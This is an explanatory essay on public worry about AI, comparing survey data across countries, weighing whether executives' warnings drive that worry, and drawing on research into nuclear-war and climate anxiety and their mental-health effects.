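Gallup's American figures suggest that wider daily use of AI would reduce worry only slightly. Among daily users, 68 percent were worried, compared with 74 percent of Americans overall. If every American became a daily user and felt as daily users do now, worry would fall by only 6 points and still be higher than Canada's 64 percent. The effect may be smaller still, because daily use may not be what makes these users less worried. Diego-Rosell told Gault that causality is "the biggest unanswered question" in the study.

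Comparisons between countries also fail to show that wider use of AI makes people less worried about it. Microsoft estimates that 44.6 percent of people in Ireland used generative AI in late 2025. Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026) gives a later American figure of 31.3 percent, from a newer edition of the same research. Ireland had a far higher share of users than America but was still one of the most worried countries in Gallup's survey. France had a similar share to Ireland, 44 percent, but became more favourable to AI over the same years.

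Growing use of AI hasn't dispelled worry within the United States either. Google found that the share of Americans who used chatbots rose from 29 to 40 percent in a year, yet only a third were more excited than concerned. Microsoft and Google sell AI and would benefit if using it relieved worry, so their figures are fairly persuasive evidence that it often doesn't.

### Do warnings explain the pattern?

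The best international evidence for the critics of AI warnings comes from English-speaking countries. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* finds that Americans, Canadians, Australians and Britons are more nervous and less excited about AI than most other nationalities. YouGov's comparison of Western countries and Morning Consult's figures on trust show a similar pattern. Nearly all the famous warnings first appeared in English, on American podcasts, in American news outlets or on X, so Canadians hear them in full, while Spaniards may get only a short summary on the evening news.

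But these countries share more than a language. They follow American politics closely, and news of American quarrels over data centres, layoffs and chatbots reaches them as quickly as extinction warnings do. Their newspapers may also be gloomier about everything. Italy, Greece and Brazil, where English is not a main language, were about as concerned as the United States in 2025. People in Finland and the Netherlands speak English about as well as any non-native speakers, yet the Finns were unusually calm about jobs and the Dutch were among the most worried. Those two results come from different surveys with different questions, but they don't support the idea that understanding English is what matters.

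North American newspapers don't mention extinction unusually often either. In the 27-country count of articles about AI's harms, extinction had a slightly smaller share in North America than overall. The general negativity of North American news could still contribute to American worry, even if talk of extinction does not.

Timing is also a problem for explanations based on recent warnings. Gault suggests that Americans may be anxious because company insiders have told them repeatedly in the past few months that AI could end all life on Earth, but Gallup finished its interviews in July 2026, and the most widely heard of those warnings came in September. The American gap is also older than the job forecasts. When the ISSP surveyed the United States in 2024, a year before Amodei's interview with Axios, Americans were already 8 points more worried about jobs than people in the average country.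 Warnings from 2023 could have contributed to that gap, but the most criticised ones came too late to do so.

Americans who have heard a lot about AI tend to be less concerned than those who have heard a little. In 2025, Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in many countries, where people who had heard a lot were more likely to be mainly excited. People online almost constantly were also less concerned than those who went online less often. The gap was large in Greece, where 20 percent of the constantly online were more concerned than excited, compared with 52 percent of the rest. These groups may be younger and more enthusiastic about AI to begin with, which could hide a frightening effect of the news, but if so, that effect must have been the weaker influence.

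Pew's newer survey offers the critics some support on jobs. People who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect it to reduce employment, according to TechSpot. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports growing awareness of AI in the countries surveyed and growing concern in some of them. Better-informed people may have picked up the executives' forecasts, or they may have formed a correct idea of what AI can now do. The survey does not distinguish between these explanations.

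Differences between countries also account for little of the variation in who worries. Bautista and colleagues calculate that they make up only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in the attitudes they studied, while the rest lies between people in the same country. In the type of model they use, the share of variation between countries is *v* / (*v* + 3.29), where *v* is the variance between countries and 3.29 is a fixed variance for individuals. A share of 6 percent gives *v* = 0.21. If 60 percent of people are worried in the average country, about 70 percent are worried in a country one standard deviation above it, and about 49 percent in a country one standard deviation below. National conditions can therefore shift a country's average considerably, but knowing whether someone is American or French would hardly help predict whether they worry about losing work to AI.

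Morning Consult finds that misinformation, job losses and data privacy are the leading concerns, and that fewer people worry about risks to human civilisation. Ipsos' *Why do we worry so much about AI?* theorises that Americans worry more than others because they are thinking of near-term, personal losses, such as loss of privacy. When the research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than named immigration or energy security, GZERO Media (2026) reports. Respondents could have had anything from deepfakes to extinction in mind, so the result shows how widespread the worry is but not what caused it.

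Chinese people report less worry about AI than Europeans do, and they probably hear fewer Western warnings because their government blocks X and controls the press. The critics would predict this pattern, but it doesn't establish that warnings cause worry. Chinese people also hear more official enthusiasm, have seen far more economic growth and may be more careful in what they tell pollsters, and any of these could explain the lower reported worry.

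Comparing English-speaking and French-speaking Canadians would test the effect of AI warnings better than any comparison between nations. The two groups have the same federal government and similar economic prospects, but follow largely separate media. A pollster could ask both groups how worried they are about AI, and which warnings they have heard, before and after the next warning spreads. If worry rose more among English speakers, and having heard the warning accounted for the difference, that would be good evidence that the warning itself made people more worried.

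## What earlier warnings about nuclear war and climate change did to mental health

American magazines accused psychiatrists and teachers of frightening students about nuclear war forty years before critics accused AI executives of frightening them about AI. In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union were building new missiles, and a large protest movement wanted both countries to freeze their arsenals. John Mack, a psychiatrist at Harvard, said the arms race was harming children's emotional lives, and many schools began to teach about nuclear war. Crisis Magazine's *The Children Against Nukes* asked whether it was necessary to "terrorize and propagandize our children". Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education* warned that such lessons might be iatrogenic, causing the illness they were supposed to cure. It objected to a guide that encouraged teachers to admit their own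 fears to the class. A milder opinion piece in The Harvard Crimson (1984) said the psychiatrists might have found a real problem, but that their conclusions "far outstrip the research thus far".

### What young people said, and how researchers asked

The best evidence of a trend comes from Jerald Bachman's yearly surveys of 17,000 to 19,000 high school seniors, which asked how often they worried about each of a list of national problems. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) reports that the share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7 percent in 1976 to 31 percent in 1982, with a similar change among girls. The share of boys who expected "nuclear or biological annihilation" in their lifetime rose from 23 to 35 percent. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and arms talks stalled during those years, so we can't tell from the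 figures whether the warnings or the events worried students more.

Most other studies questioned young people only once, and in very different ways. Beardslee describes these surveys in *The Prospect of Nuclear War*, except for the last, which comes from Thompson (1992).

| Who answered | What researchers asked for | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6,851 Finns aged 12 to 18 | Their three main fears | 81% named war |
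| About 1,000 Toronto students, 1984 | Their three greatest worries | 51% named war and peace |
| The same Toronto students | Ratings of nine possible worries | 63% called nuclear war very important |
| 913 Californians aged 11 to 19, 1983 | Ratings of 20 possible worries | 58% worried about nuclear war, which ranked third |
| 514 American teenagers, 1984 | The likelihood of nuclear war in their lifetime | 51% said somewhat likely, 15% very likely |
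| 356 Chicago-area students, 1983–84 | Problems facing the world | About 20% named nuclear war or nuclear energy |
| American college students, 1986 | Concerns raised without prompting | 18% named nuclear war |

Critics were right that some of the questions were leading. Beardslee, who ran one of the first studies with Mack, admitted that their questionnaire was entirely about nuclear matters, so students knew what the researchers were interested in. Later researchers hid the nuclear questions among others about grades, jobs and family. In California, the death of a parent and bad grades both ranked above nuclear war.

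But prompting can't explain all of the worry. In the early 1960s, Escalona asked 311 children how the world might be different in ten years, without mentioning war (*Children's responses to the nuclear war threat*, 1964). *Nuclear Issues and Student Anxiety* (Schell, 1986) reports that 70 percent of them brought up war or peace, though some may have been expecting peace rather than fearing war. In Toronto, listing nuclear war among the possible worries raised the share who considered it important by only 12 percentage points.

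The psychiatrist Robert Coles made a different objection. After interviewing young people over several sessions, he concluded that serious nuclear worry was largely confined to the children of upper-class parents active in the antinuclear movement, and he suspected that some were pretending. If he was right, the fear came mainly from anxious parents. Beardslee replied that Coles did not report how many children he had interviewed or how he chose them. Bachman's much larger surveys also provided evidence against Coles's conclusion. Students who did not plan to go to college were more pessimistic than those who did, and 46 percent of black students expected annihilation, compared with 34 percent of white students. Half the students surveyed in California had never discussed nuclear war with their parents, and most had learned about it from television, school and newspapers.

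There were some signs of distress. In Toronto, 8 percent of students felt fear or anxiety about nuclear war almost every day, and 16 percent had sought counselling or advice about it at school. The second figure is surprisingly high and may include students who only asked a teacher a question. A small group of the Finns reported effects on their daily functioning. But Beardslee concluded in 1986 that no study had shown that the nuclear threat caused serious mental illness in young people, and that no large study had tested whether it did.

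Adults seemed less troubled. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that most Americans rarely worried about nuclear war and did nothing to prevent it, though most expected to die if it happened. In one local survey, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three. Fiske compared the typical American to a friend of hers who had a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer. The friend said she was afraid if someone asked, but she seldom thought about it and went on with her normal life.

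### The Day After

On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri and the suffering of its survivors. An estimated 80 to 100 million Americans watched it. *War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987) reports that the American Psychiatric Association and other medical bodies warned beforehand of psychological side effects. The federal emergency agency took on extra staff to deal with them. Afterwards, hardly anyone systematically recorded whether these effects had occurred.

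Researchers were better prepared to measure opinions. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes telephone surveys of random national samples on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it. Other researchers questioned people weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again later. Fiske brought together more than a dozen of these studies.

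The film's clearest effect was to make people think about nuclear war much more often, but this faded after several weeks. They also had less hope of food, medical care or survival after an attack. Many found the film frightening or depressing, and some were more worried afterwards. The emotional effect lasted at least two weeks, though not every study found one. Opinions on arms control and defence spending did not change.

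People who had not watched the film also thought more about nuclear war, felt more hopeless and had less desire to survive one. The publicity probably affected them, since Overpeck (2012) describes weeks of media coverage. The Soviet Union also walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe three days after the broadcast, which may have made people gloomier by the time they answered a second survey in December.

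Researchers disagreed about whether the film left people feeling powerless. Fiske found no effect on people's confidence that they could influence decisions about war and peace. Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and reported in *Fallout From The Day After* (1989) that this confidence fell. They called the reactions "depressive", but their respondents, especially those who had watched, were more likely than before to intend to take part in activities against nuclear war.

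Few people seem to have followed through. Fiske reports no flood of letters or calls to the White House, Congress or the networks. Some people called a toll-free number or contacted campaign groups, mostly to ask for information. People who became activists tended to think about nuclear war often and to believe that citizens could prevent it.

The film also did not start a lasting rise in alarm. Powell, in a master's thesis on the period, finds that Americans' sense that nuclear war was near had peaked in 1982 and was already declining when the film appeared. *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984* finds that students tended to cope by deciding that nuclear war was not imminent, rather than that it was inevitable. If people respond to AI in the same way, repeated warnings will leave many of them believing in the danger but thinking it is far off.

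### Did frequent nuclear worry go with poorer mental health?

The link between worry about nuclear war and mental health depended on the kind of worry. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* used the same yearly surveys as Bachman to separate two attitudes that earlier researchers had combined as "nuclear anxiety". The two attitudes, concern and despair, were barely correlated. Students with more nuclear concern were more interested in government and more confident that they could influence it. Those with more nuclear despair had lower self-esteem, felt politically alienated and showed various signs of poor mental health.

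This helps explain why the Californian students who worried most about nuclear war scored better on self-esteem and adjustment than the others, and were more hopeful of preventing it. It also helps explain why the most fearful students in Toronto felt more able to influence politics than their classmates did.

Only one of these studies followed people for years to see whether fear came before illness. For *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (2004), Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues asked Finnish high school students how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. The students answered in the six weeks before the Gulf War of January 1991. Nearly five years later, 626 of them completed the General Health Questionnaire, which screens for strain, low mood, sleeplessness and similar problems. A score of 5 or more suggested a common mental disorder.

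| Fear of nuclear war in 1990–91 | Students | Scored 5 or more in 1995 | Adjusted odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 262 | 24% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% | 1.35 (0.88 to 2.05) |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% | 2.01 (1.26 to 3.21) |

The odds ratios adjust for the students' general anxiety and how they typically coped with stress. An odds ratio of 2.01 would raise the share with high scores from 24 to about 39 percent, so the adjustment removed little of the difference. The range in brackets for the middle group includes 1, so occasional fear may have made no difference.

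This is better evidence of lasting harm than any study of AI anxiety, but it does not prove that the fear caused the later problems. The students did not take the same screening test in 1990, so some may already have had the symptoms it detects. General anxiety also predicted the later problems much more strongly, with the most anxious students having 4.5 times the odds of the calmest. Despite the article's title, Poikolainen and colleagues leave open whether frequent fear damages mental health or only reveals an existing vulnerability. They also did not record what had frightened the students. A war was about to begin, and many may have been reacting to the news rather than to a warning.

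Fear of nuclear war returned when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) surveyed 3,091 adults that March. Greater fear of nuclear war was linked to higher odds of probable depression (odds ratio 1.22), but no more strongly than greater fear of conventional war (1.25). Many people presumably feared both. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* found more depression and anxiety among Czech students who feared nuclear war. Their fear was only weakly related to how often they followed news of the invasion, so news exposure does not seem to have been the main difference between frightened students and calm ones.

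Schell came closest to testing Commentary's claim that teaching children about the danger makes them anxious. Her study of 199 Canadian seventh-graders compared classes that took a course on nuclear issues with classes that did not. Those who took the course became marginally more anxious, but also felt significantly more in control. Among 52 university students, a similar course made no significant difference. Commentary was probably right that lessons could add a little fear, but these results don't suggest that the lessons terrorised students.

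### Climate anxiety

Climate change revived the dispute. In 2021 Caroline Hickman, a psychotherapist at the University of Bath, and her colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries. Fifty-nine percent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 84 percent were at least moderately worried. Three quarters said the future was frightening, and 56 percent said humanity was doomed. More than 45 percent said their feelings about climate change negatively affected their daily life, such as their sleep, eating, studies or relationships.

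This last figure, which has no equivalent for AI, is weaker evidence of harm than it seems. The respondents came from an online panel and decided for themselves what had caused their difficulties. The 45 percent could include both someone who lost an hour's sleep after a documentary and someone who had stopped going to school. The share was also much higher in India, Nigeria and the Philippines than in Britain or the United States. Many young Filipinos have lived through destructive typhoons, so their distress isn't only a response to warnings.

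Eric Lewandowski and colleagues later put similar questions to nearly 16,000 Americans of the same ages. Their study, published in 2024, found that 58 percent were very or extremely worried and 38 percent reported an effect on daily life. Researchers at Yale University, who use short screening tests for anxiety reworded to ask about climate change, class only about 3 percent of American adults as having potentially serious climate anxiety, though nearly two thirds say they are at least somewhat worried. Yale's sample includes older people, who tend to be less distressed, but the stricter questions probably account for much of the difference.

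Research on whether climate anxiety leads to action is mixed. The psychologists Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia, who published the most widely used climate anxiety questionnaire in 2020, found no link with behaviour among Americans. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues then studied more than 12,000 people, mostly students, in 32 countries. More anxious people had poorer mental wellbeing in 31 countries. They were more likely to take steps such as saving energy in 24, and to take part in activism in only 12. A single survey can't show whether the anxiety came before the poorer wellbeing or the action.

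An Australian study followed 2,244 young people from about age 10 to 19. Those whose worry about climate change stayed high had more symptoms of depression at the end than those who worried moderately. They also took more interest in news and politics. As with nuclear war, some of the people who seemed to be suffering were also the most engaged, so a campaign that calmed them might make them less active.

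### A disorder or a reasonable response

Psychologists disagree about how to describe climate anxiety. In 2017 the American Psychological Association described eco-anxiety as "a chronic fear of environmental doom", which sounds like an illness, but psychiatry's diagnostic manual does not list it as one. Hickman and many other therapists regard climate anxiety as a healthy response to a real danger. They object that treating it as a disorder blames young people for a problem that governments have failed to solve. In Hickman's survey, respondents who thought their government had failed them tended to be more distressed.

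Part of this disagreement comes from confusing whether a fear is justified with whether it is disabling. A man waiting for cancer test results has good reason to be afraid, but he may still need help if he can't eat or work. An irrational fear can also be harmless, like a fear of sharks in someone who lives far from the sea.

The label also affects who gets help. Doctors who treated every strong worry about the climate as a symptom would count many healthy activists as patients. But if they assumed all such worry was healthy, they could miss students like the ones in despair over nuclear war, whose low self-esteem and alienation might need attention regardless of the nuclear threat.

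### How far the comparison holds for AI

Like *The Day After*, an AI extinction warning concerns a catastrophe that nobody has experienced, that ordinary people have little control over, and that most people learn about from the media. The nuclear evidence suggests that a single warning, even one with a very large audience, will make people think about the danger for a few weeks and upset some of them, without changing many opinions. The polls after Jacob Coxon's resignation fit this so far, since expectations of harm in daily life hardly changed.

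Longer-term comparisons are less reliable. The danger of nuclear war visibly receded in the late 1980s, when the superpowers signed treaties and began to dismantle missiles. AI is becoming more capable every few months, so people who put the danger out of mind may keep being reminded of it. People experience climate change through floods and heatwaves as well as forecasts, and AI now causes real incidents too, such as the break-ins of summer 2026.

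Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is something hundreds of millions of people use every day, and that experience can either reassure or alarm them. Warnings about AI also come partly from people who sell it, whereas the physicists who built the atomic bomb and then warned about it were not selling the public a product.

The biggest difference is that AI threatens people's incomes. A bank clerk might have feared dying in a nuclear war, but she had no reason to think she would lose her job to it first. Someone who fears losing work to AI worries about rent and status, and that worry may return every day at work. Studies of nuclear and climate anxiety may therefore be a fair guide to fear of extinction, but they are likely to underestimate the harm from fear of mass automation. Research on job insecurity is a better guide to that harm. However, a worried worker can save money, learn a new skill or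 look for a safer job, while most of the students in Toronto believed that neither they nor their parents could do much to prevent a nuclear attack.
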